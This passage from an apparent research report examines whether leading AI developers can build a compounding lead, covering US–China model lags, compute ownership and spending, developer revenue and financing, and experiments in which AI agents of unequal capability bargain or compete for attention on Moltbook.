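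Irregular release dates also affect the measured lag. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 157 in July, and the follower releases a model that scores 153 in August. The follower's lag is seven months if measured from the leader's January model, but one month if measured from the July model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores, which gives a lag of about four and a half months in this example.

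### What a lag is worth in points

Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, or 4.7 points every four months. But open models were 8 points behind on average in early 2026, which is nearly seven months of progress at that rate. Most of this discrepancy comes from the lenient rule for catching up, which gives the four-month lag. The stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which is equivalent to 7 points.

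If progress doubled to 28 points a year and followers stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow from about 8 points to 16, as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The followers' researchers would then have much worse tools than the leader's researchers.

### China and the United States

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its high rank in a test of building web pages. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a similar test by Bloomberg Businessweek, in which seven Chinese and American models each built an online coffee shop. Most of the shops worked perfectly, so the test is weak evidence of which model is most capable. But the prices differed widely. The shop cost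 $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

The result was different on a harder test, in which AISI and CAISI measured whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it relies on this one test.

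*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the best American model at 1,503 and the best Chinese model at 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts the same gap at 2.7%. This widely quoted percentage has no useful meaning because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models.

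Epoch AI's scores show how long Chinese developers needed to match particular American models.

| American model | Chinese model that matched or passed it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 14 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 7 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 4 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9 months |
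| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8 months |

Followers took longest to catch up with GPT-4, and the delay has gone up and down since. Kimi K2.6 still scored about two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was six months old by the end of May 2026.

The best current estimate of China's lag behind the US in AI is probably six and a half to eight months. The lower figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares results across dozens of tests. The higher figure is CAISI's estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found China behind, yet people keep describing it as catching up. She thinks that description has more to do with fear of losing a race than with the models.

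### How long a developer stays on top

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, but no American company has kept first place for long. By Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, OpenAI took first place with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the leader then changed four times in less than ten months. Google overtook OpenAI in November, OpenAI returned to the top in December, Google led again from 19 February 2026, and OpenAI regained the lead on 5 March. The median spell at the top was 70 days, counting OpenAI's last one, which had lasted at least 84 days and was still running when the data ended in late May.

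Anthropic nearly caused another change in the lead on 5 February, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model, but OpenAI released one with a slightly higher score the same day. Some of the changes in the lead may be noise, because several margins were under one point and the scores are uncertain by several points.

These short spells count against the idea that a small lead among the best-funded companies quickly becomes a large one, at least for the models they release. OpenAI and Google both have many chips, so we can't infer from them what happens to a company with far fewer.

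### How followers catch up

Followers can sometimes learn from little more than an announcement. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. By comparison, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The shorter gap fits Forethought's claim that OpenAI's announcement made such models easier to reproduce, but the dates don't show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI rather than working out for itself.

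DeepSeek also provided a clear example of distillation when it released R1. It published a smaller model alongside it, made by training one of Alibaba's open models on R1's outputs. Distillation from closed American models is harder to document. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot distilled American models and trained partly on restricted American chips in other countries. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

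Heffernan also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the lead the United States would otherwise have over China. The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute, which would imply a lead of about 13 months. That figure is plausible, because a sixteenfold advantage is worth 12.6 months if a leading developer's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed. The share credited to distillation is more doubtful, because published methods, rented chips and Chinese developers' own discoveries should also narrow the gap.

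Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks. A model trained on another model's answers learns mainly from what those answers contain, so a developer that blocks dangerous requests may also make the skills needed to answer them harder to copy.

There is less evidence about hiring. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. Chinese companies therefore have many talented people to hire, but these figures don't show how many months a company gains when it recruits someone from a rival.

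The decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability is much better documented. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a ninetieth of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 4 half a year earlier, and the two models have similar scores. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. If Moonshot did use distillation, the estimate also leaves out the compute used to train the models that Kimi K2.5 learned from.

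Running a model has become cheaper too. On the tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out about five months later. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs because companies choose their own profit margins, but customers still respond to prices. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem, so he apparently considers the cheaper model worse.

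### Followers without enough chips

Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the leaders even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute. This is the strongest evidence against the view that capability simply follows compute. But the ratio compares countries, not companies. American companies split the American total, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad, so the difference in compute between two particular developers may be much smaller.

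Chinese models may be falling further behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis from late November, Ahmed (2026) warns that their lag could reach nine months. Ahmed blames export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag does grow that long, it will be hard to tell which of these was responsible, because all three are happening at once.

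### Why the public record may understate the gap

When two models both get nearly everything right on a test, their scores are close even if their abilities are not. CAISI reduces this problem by comparing the odds of success instead of the percentages. On its scale, a rise from 50% to 91% counts as much as a rise from 91% to 99%, since each multiplies the odds by about ten. But when scores are near 100%, the result still depends on a handful of failures, and if a model solves every problem, the test can't measure how much more it could do.

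Followers may also prepare more heavily for public tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks this may be why. The longer lags on some less familiar tests, such as the one about furniture, are consistent with this explanation. However, AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

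A lag can also be measured only for levels that followers have already reached. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, and its lead in months won't be clear until an open model reaches that score.

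The largest uncertainty comes from unreleased models. As METR found at Anthropic, a company can speed up its own research with a model that nobody outside can use. Suppose the leader's real lead over a follower grows from six months to ten, but the leader also starts holding back each new model for four months. If the follower releases its models immediately, outsiders will still measure a lag of six months.

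### How to tell a stable gap from a growing one

To find out whether the gap is growing, evaluators would need to give the leader's and the follower's models the same private tests every few months, with tasks hard enough that neither gets close to full marks. They would also need to know when each developer first had a model at a given level, rather than when it released one. If the delay between the leader and followers reaching each new level gets longer, followers are falling further behind in time. If the delay stays the same but both reach new levels faster, the gap in capability still grows.

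A growing gap wouldn't prove that the lead is compounding, because the leader might have bought more chips. METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. Comparing this with the same estimate for a follower over the same months, and accounting for each company's chips, would help show whether the better model widened the gap.

A large difference in speed of improvement should show up quickly. If the leader gained 28 points in a year and the follower gained 14, a gap of 8 points would become 22, far more than the margin of error. But even this change would not appear in public scores if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

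## Whether earnings buy a lasting lead in compute

Followers can copy a leader's methods, but they have to pay for their own chips. The capability-wealth loop widens the gap between developers only if each step, from models to revenue to chips and back to models, favours whoever is already ahead. The leader also has to turn its revenue into working chips before rivals catch up.

### Who has the chips

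Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. It measured compute in H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and converted other chips to that unit.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100s) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
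| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI may not have been ahead of Google DeepMind in compute, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, most of it from chips Google designs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent it from these companies and others.

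The largest owners of compute are still buying more. Quartz (2026) reports that the top four, excluding Oracle, raised their capital spending from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the Financial Times put their planned spending for the year at about $725 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

No single site stays the largest for long. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had the most computing capacity in September 2024. By the end of May 2026, the lead had changed six more times, among sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Epoch AI. The record capacity doubles about every seven months. In a November ranking by electrical power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts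 and OpenAI's site in Abilene has 824, but these estimates can easily be wrong by 40%, so the order is uncertain.

### From better models to revenue

An AI company's revenue can grow very quickly. Anthropic's rose 30-fold, from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

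| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | Spent $34 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion | Press reports of a presentation to investors; the loss comes partly from an unnamed source |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion | Company filing |
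| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion | Company filing |

The figures for 2025 come from the Financial Times, as cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). OpenAI's later figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and Anthropic's from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Quarterly figures in such filings are normally unaudited. OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, whereas quarterly revenue of $10 billion amounts to only $40 billion a year.

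*Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times as high that year, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was 1.7 times OpenAI's. OpenAI had more chips and still lost its revenue lead within about a year, which is the opposite of what we would expect if revenue simply bought compute and compute brought in more revenue.

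Anthropic won customers largely through one product, the programming tool Claude Code, rather than by having the best model on general tests. It never held first place on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and May 2026. Amazon and Google also invested in it early. We can't infer from this one success how likely a smaller developer is to overtake a larger one, because we picked Anthropic for its growth.

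Anthropic's lead in revenue is now under pressure. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though that rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Meta and Microsoft had been spending billions of dollars on Anthropic's models and have begun to push their staff towards in-house alternatives. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, rose tenfold after early August.

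### From revenue to chips

Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The share fell to 48% in the second quarter. Its nine-month totals imply that the share then rose to about 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent roughly $9.8 billion on compute. All of these shares are far above the 10% of income that Sytsma's model allows a country to reinvest.

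After paying for compute and its other costs, Anthropic had nothing left over. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue. Revenue therefore pays for much of the compute these companies use now, but they need outside financing for most of their expansion.

The timing of compute purchases supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, when it would have had to order much of that capacity, its revenue was only about $0.8 billion a quarter, so suppliers and investors were betting on future sales.

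This delay is longer than the four to eight months that followers have recently needed to match a leading model. If a developer uses revenue from its best model to order chips, rivals may have an equally good model before the chips arrive. Renting finished data centres is quicker. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that SpaceX would start supplying computing power to Anthropic that month.

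Outside money weakens the loop, since investors can fund a trailing company with poor earnings. Investors still pay for OpenAI's chips, for example, even though Anthropic earns more. But success also attracts investors. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion in a private sale to buyers including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft. Together, the two sums are more than three times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

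The loop can also run in reverse, with falling revenue leaving a company less able to pay for compute. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's spending commitments at $900.9 billion, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September. If revenue fell by a quarter from October's rate of about $81 billion a year, it would not cover those payments, let alone salaries. Anthropic has cash to fall back on, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

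Some of Anthropic's financing would also cost more if its revenue fell short. Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom through notes that convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom may then convert the notes at 85% of the share price.

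### From chips to better models

The differences in compute among the top American developers are too small to give any of them much of a lead. If a leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 amounted to less than two months of progress. Its nearly threefold advantage over SpaceXAI amounted to about five months.

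Serving customers also uses chips that could do research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent at least two-thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If those shares applied to the companies' totals at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had about 870,000 H100s for research and Anthropic about 790,000. The comparison is rough because it mixes periods, but it suggests a company with fewer chips and fewer users can do nearly as much research as a larger rival.

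Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used, but none of its models led Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and May 2026. It paid for that compute mostly with advertising revenue. A company therefore doesn't need good AI models to afford chips, and chips alone don't produce the best model. This doesn't mean that chips matter little. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements, and it gave its most advanced models much higher priority only late that year.

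SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, then rented the whole site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor. A company with enough revenue can rent compute in this way much faster than anyone could build a new data centre. The deal also leaves Anthropic dependent on a rival, because either side can end the May agreement with 90 days' notice.

Even with enough money, Chinese developers can't buy the best chips for use at home, because American law prevents it. In January 2026, Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s, compared with about 470,000 at New Carlisle. The gap in research spending is wider. OpenAI's budget for R&D compute in 2024 was about 23 times Z.ai's in the year to mid-2025. By the same conversion as before, that difference equals a lead of about 14 months, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber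 tests.

The spending figures are older than the model, and Z.ai's budget may have grown a lot since. Even so, a developer with little compute can evidently stay fairly close to the leaders while it can copy. We can't tell from this how Chinese developers would do if copying became harder, or how much further they would get with unrestricted chips.

### What makes a lead in compute last

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers of large AI models. They also found economies of scale that could concentrate the market later, since a developer pays for research once, however many customers it has.

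Anthropic's accounts show how large this effect can be. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for research, training and internal use. A rival with the same research bill and a tenth of the customers would take in $1.6 billion, spend $0.2 billion on serving customers, and lose about $4.5 billion before paying any staff. It would need patient investors or a much cheaper way to do research, which copying provides.

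Korinek and Vipra also worry about companies that control several stages of the business. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains models and owns part of Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies profit from compute whichever developer is ahead, so they may have the most lasting advantage.

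Shortages favour companies that ordered early. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and a newcomer has to compete with them for supplies. Chips also need fast memory, which only a few companies make, including Micron, which bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. Data centres need power as well, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) lists grid connection delays among the risks Anthropic reported. Long contracts can secure scarce capacity, but they also commit the buyer to its cost. About 80% of the spending Anthropic had planned by September could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

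However, a lead in compute shrinks as newer chips offer more for the money. A dollar has bought about 30% more AI computing power each year, so a follower can match a three-year-old, $10 billion purchase for about $4.6 billion. Old chips keep their value better in a shortage, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. The rapid growth of every developer's total compute is a bigger problem for the leader. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was only 6% of what it had two years later. Past purchases therefore give a developer very little protection, and it has to outspend its rivals every year to stay ahead.

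New suppliers also help followers. SpaceX, for example, only recently started to rent out its data centres. Anthropic now uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and wrote its own software to divide work among them. It also plans to lease chips directly and put them in other companies' buildings, which would make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic could still both pull away from everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock each year, while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. For the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks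 this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### Agents that pay for their own compute

All of this evidence is about companies. Nobody appears to have shown an AI agent paying for its own compute from its earnings for any length of time, so the idea that agents can earn money, buy compute with it and then earn more is still supported only by argument.

The bill for running an agent need not be large. Under the May agreement, Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100s and part of a second site, or at most $50,000 a year per H100. One chip can serve several agents at once, so an agent that did useful paid work might well earn enough to cover its share. But that would only buy more running time. Anthropic's bill for training, research and internal use came to at least $5.9 billion in six months, about as much as 240,000 agents would pay over the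 same period if each rented a whole H100 at that price.

A convincing demonstration would need complete accounts that include any money or help from the owner and distinguish payment for work from gifts and lucky investments. The accounts would also have to cover the agents that went broke, because if enough people give an agent money to trade with, a few of those agents will profit by chance.

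## What experiments show when unequal AI agents interact

An AI agent that regularly got better deals than its trading partners could more easily pay for its own compute. Researchers have begun to test this by having agents bargain with each other. Their experiments compare agents that use different models, so we can infer little about developers or countries from the results.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

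In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers got an average discount of about 6%. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more for the same goods when buying from DeepSeek-R1, and received 7% to 14% less when selling to it. The weaker models were GPT-3.5, which was already old, and two small Qwen models from Alibaba.

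These figures probably understate the sellers' losses. Zhu and colleagues describe the figures as lost earnings but calculated them from the prices buyers paid. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price of $90 is 10% lower but cuts the profit in half.

The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Average discounts differed by up to 14.9 percentage points when different models sold to GPT-3.5, compared with at most 2.6 points when different models bought from it. In a market like this one, a shop would gain more from a better agent than its customers would.

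Total profit depended on both the profit margin and the number of deals closed. GPT-4o-mini had the best margin but often failed to reach a deal, while GPT-3.5 closed many deals for very little profit. GPT-4.1 balanced margin with deals closed and made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

Buyers' agents bargained worse when they had more money. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the budget with the worst results than at the one with the best. Part of this difference arises because an agent with a small budget can only accept a low price. But some agents with large budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price, so wealth can weaken an agent's position if the agent handles it badly.

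### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got $100 to spend. Their agents then traded for a week without further human input. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

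The company ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. An agent using Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than one using Haiku, and bought the same item for $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

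The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

Nobody lost money by having Haiku, because the real deals came from a market where everyone had Opus. But the employees didn't know this when they rated the deals. A customer who can't tell that her agent is weak has no reason to replace it, so a gap between agents might persist even when she could afford a better one.

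### Does the provider matter more than capability?

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) reached a more complicated result with more recent models. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller who could make a product for $30 a unit and a buyer who could resell it for $60 had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

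More capable models created more value for the two sides to share. When copies of the same top-tier model negotiated with each other, they earned 98.9% of the maximum possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the lowest tier. One side accepted a contract that would lose it money in 19% of the lowest tier's negotiations and in none of the top tier's.

Who got the larger share depended heavily on which company made the model. The table shows how the three companies' best models did against each other. The figures for Qwen3-Max as buyer and the averages are calculated from the results for each pairing.

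| Model | Share of joint profit as buyer | Share as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of its gains than its capability is. Their evidence is limited because they matched models from different companies only at the top tier, where capabilities were similar, and never had a leading model from one company bargain with a small model from another. Capability clearly mattered when both models came from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 took 52% of the profit when buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini and 65% when selling to it, an advantage about as large as Gemini's over the other two companies' models.

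*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found that bargaining skill differs from general ability. Of the six models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet sold well but bought badly. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two get similar scores on general tests. A developer could therefore lead on most benchmarks and still offer a model that loses money for its users in negotiations.

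### What patience is worth

Liang and Xu also gave each agent a discount factor, which determines how much of a deal's value the agent loses with every extra round. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% per round, and an agent with 0.4 loses 60%. Each agent knew both factors.

In the standard theory of bargaining, if both sides know everything relevant, whoever makes the first offer gets this share:

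share = (1 − other side's factor) / (1 − own factor × other side's factor)

A patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that makes the first offer to an impatient one with 0.4 should get 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94% of the total. If the impatient agent makes the first offer, it should get only 0.1 / 0.64, or about 16%. It has to settle for a poor deal because waiting for a better one would leave it with even less.

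Patient AI agents got a larger share of the profit, but their advantage was smaller than theory predicts. When two copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got 71% of the profit on average if they were the patient side and 40% if the seller was. Theory predicts about 91% and 13% for this experiment. The agents tended to split the profit more evenly, which protected the weaker side.

Liang and Xu analyzed four factors that together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the model's tier for 8%. The provider was not one of the four factors, so this analysis can't show whether patience matters more than the provider. In a direct comparison of effect sizes, changing which agent was patient moved the buyer's share by about 35 points, while changing which company's model was the seller moved it by 7 to 18 points.

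Among people, patience often depends on wealth, since someone who needs cash for rent can't wait for a better offer. An AI agent's patience can be a number in its instructions, which a poor user can set as high as a rich user can. If every user set it high, the advantage would disappear and negotiations would probably take longer. In a real market, the other agent also might not treat the number as credible.

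In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling.

In the one test of extra computing power, Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before it replied. More reasoning led to faster agreement but did not significantly change the buyer's share either. However, both sides were copies of GPT-5.2 with the same reasoning setting, so any advantage would have cancelled out. Testing whether more compute increases bargaining power would require letting only one side reason for longer.

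### Whether the gains compound

None of these experiments runs a long contest in which agents start each round with the profits from the last. To see why this matters, suppose an agent starts with a stake of 1 and makes 5% on it per round, while its rival only breaks even. The table shows what the agent has after 50 rounds.

| What the agent does with its winnings | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
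| Sets them aside and stakes 1 every time | 3.5 |
| Adds them to the next stake | 11.5 |
| Also buys better models, so that each doubling of its wealth adds one percentage point to its 5% edge | about 32 |

Reinvestment makes a large difference, but only the bottom row shows compounding in the strict sense. In the middle row, the agent's percentage growth stays the same however rich it gets, and it pulls ahead because it bargains better. If the rival copied its methods after 20 rounds, both would grow at 5% and the ratio of their wealth would stay at about 2.7. In the bottom row, the richer agent would still grow faster than an equally skilled rival, because it can afford a better model.

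The advantage also has to persist as the stakes increase, and Project Deal suggests that would be difficult. Each employee took part in about five deals, so having Opus instead of Haiku was worth roughly $14 over the week, even without counting the extra deals. If someone earned 14% a week on $100 and reinvested all of it, they would have about $90,000 after a year. That is more than 20 times the value of everything the agents sold in the real market, so they would run out of goods to trade long before then.

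None of these experiments lets agents spend their winnings on more capability, so they don't test that link in the capability-wealth loop. Anthropic, for example, assigned Opus and Haiku at random. Running the same market twice, once with better models and extra processing for sale between rounds and once without, would test it. If early winners pulled further ahead when they could buy upgrades, the loop would have some experimental support.

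### Attention on Moltbook

Agents can also compete for attention and reputation, which may bring them customers later. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It closely resembles Reddit, where people post in communities and vote on each other's posts.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics over two weeks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) studied the whole site for its first three and a half days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 days and also counted upvotes. The table gives the Gini coefficients from these studies, where 0 means all accounts are equal and a value near 1 means a few have almost everything.

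| What the researchers counted | Gini coefficient | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments in five Moltbook communities | 0.84 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Posts and comments in the matching Reddit communities | 0.47 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Posts and comments on all of Moltbook | 0.84 | Holtz |
| Posts on Moltbook | 0.60 | Price and colleagues |
| Upvotes received on Moltbook | 0.99 | Price and colleagues |

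The most active 1% of accounts wrote 48% of the text in the five Moltbook communities, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. One agent published 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, or about one every five minutes, while the busiest Reddit user published 216.

Upvotes are a better measure of influence than the number of posts, because an operator can program an agent to post as often as the site allows. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes, but upvote counts may not be very reliable either. One post received 886,840 upvotes, nearly 60 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. Scripts or mass-registered accounts could have cast many of those votes.

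Despite this inequality, Moltbook does not seem to have developed lasting leaders in its early weeks. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, mapped who replied to whom each day and ranked the agents with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents who themselves get a lot of attention. The top agents' share of influence dropped sharply after the first few days, and different agents ranked highest on different days.

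The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 got replies, and only one got replies that named real accounts or posts. Those replies disagreed with each other.

These findings are consistent with the Gini coefficient of 0.99 for upvotes, because Price and colleagues counted each account's total upvotes, whereas Li and colleagues looked at replies day by day. An agent with one very popular post stays near the top in total upvotes long after other agents have stopped replying to that post.

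### Why one snapshot is not enough

Suppose 100 agents use a site where one of them, picked at random, gets all the upvotes each day. The Gini coefficient for any single day is 0.99, but after 1,000 days each agent has won about ten times, and the coefficient for the whole period is only about 0.18. If the same agent won every day, the daily coefficient would also be 0.99, so a single day's figures can't distinguish the two cases. To detect compounding, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time and check whether having more upvotes makes an account's total grow by a higher percentage.

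The closest evidence from Moltbook is that accounts that started posting earlier received more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account and the latest group 1.9. These averages depend heavily on a few very popular accounts, but the median was also much higher in the earliest group, at 21 upvotes compared with 1 in the latest.

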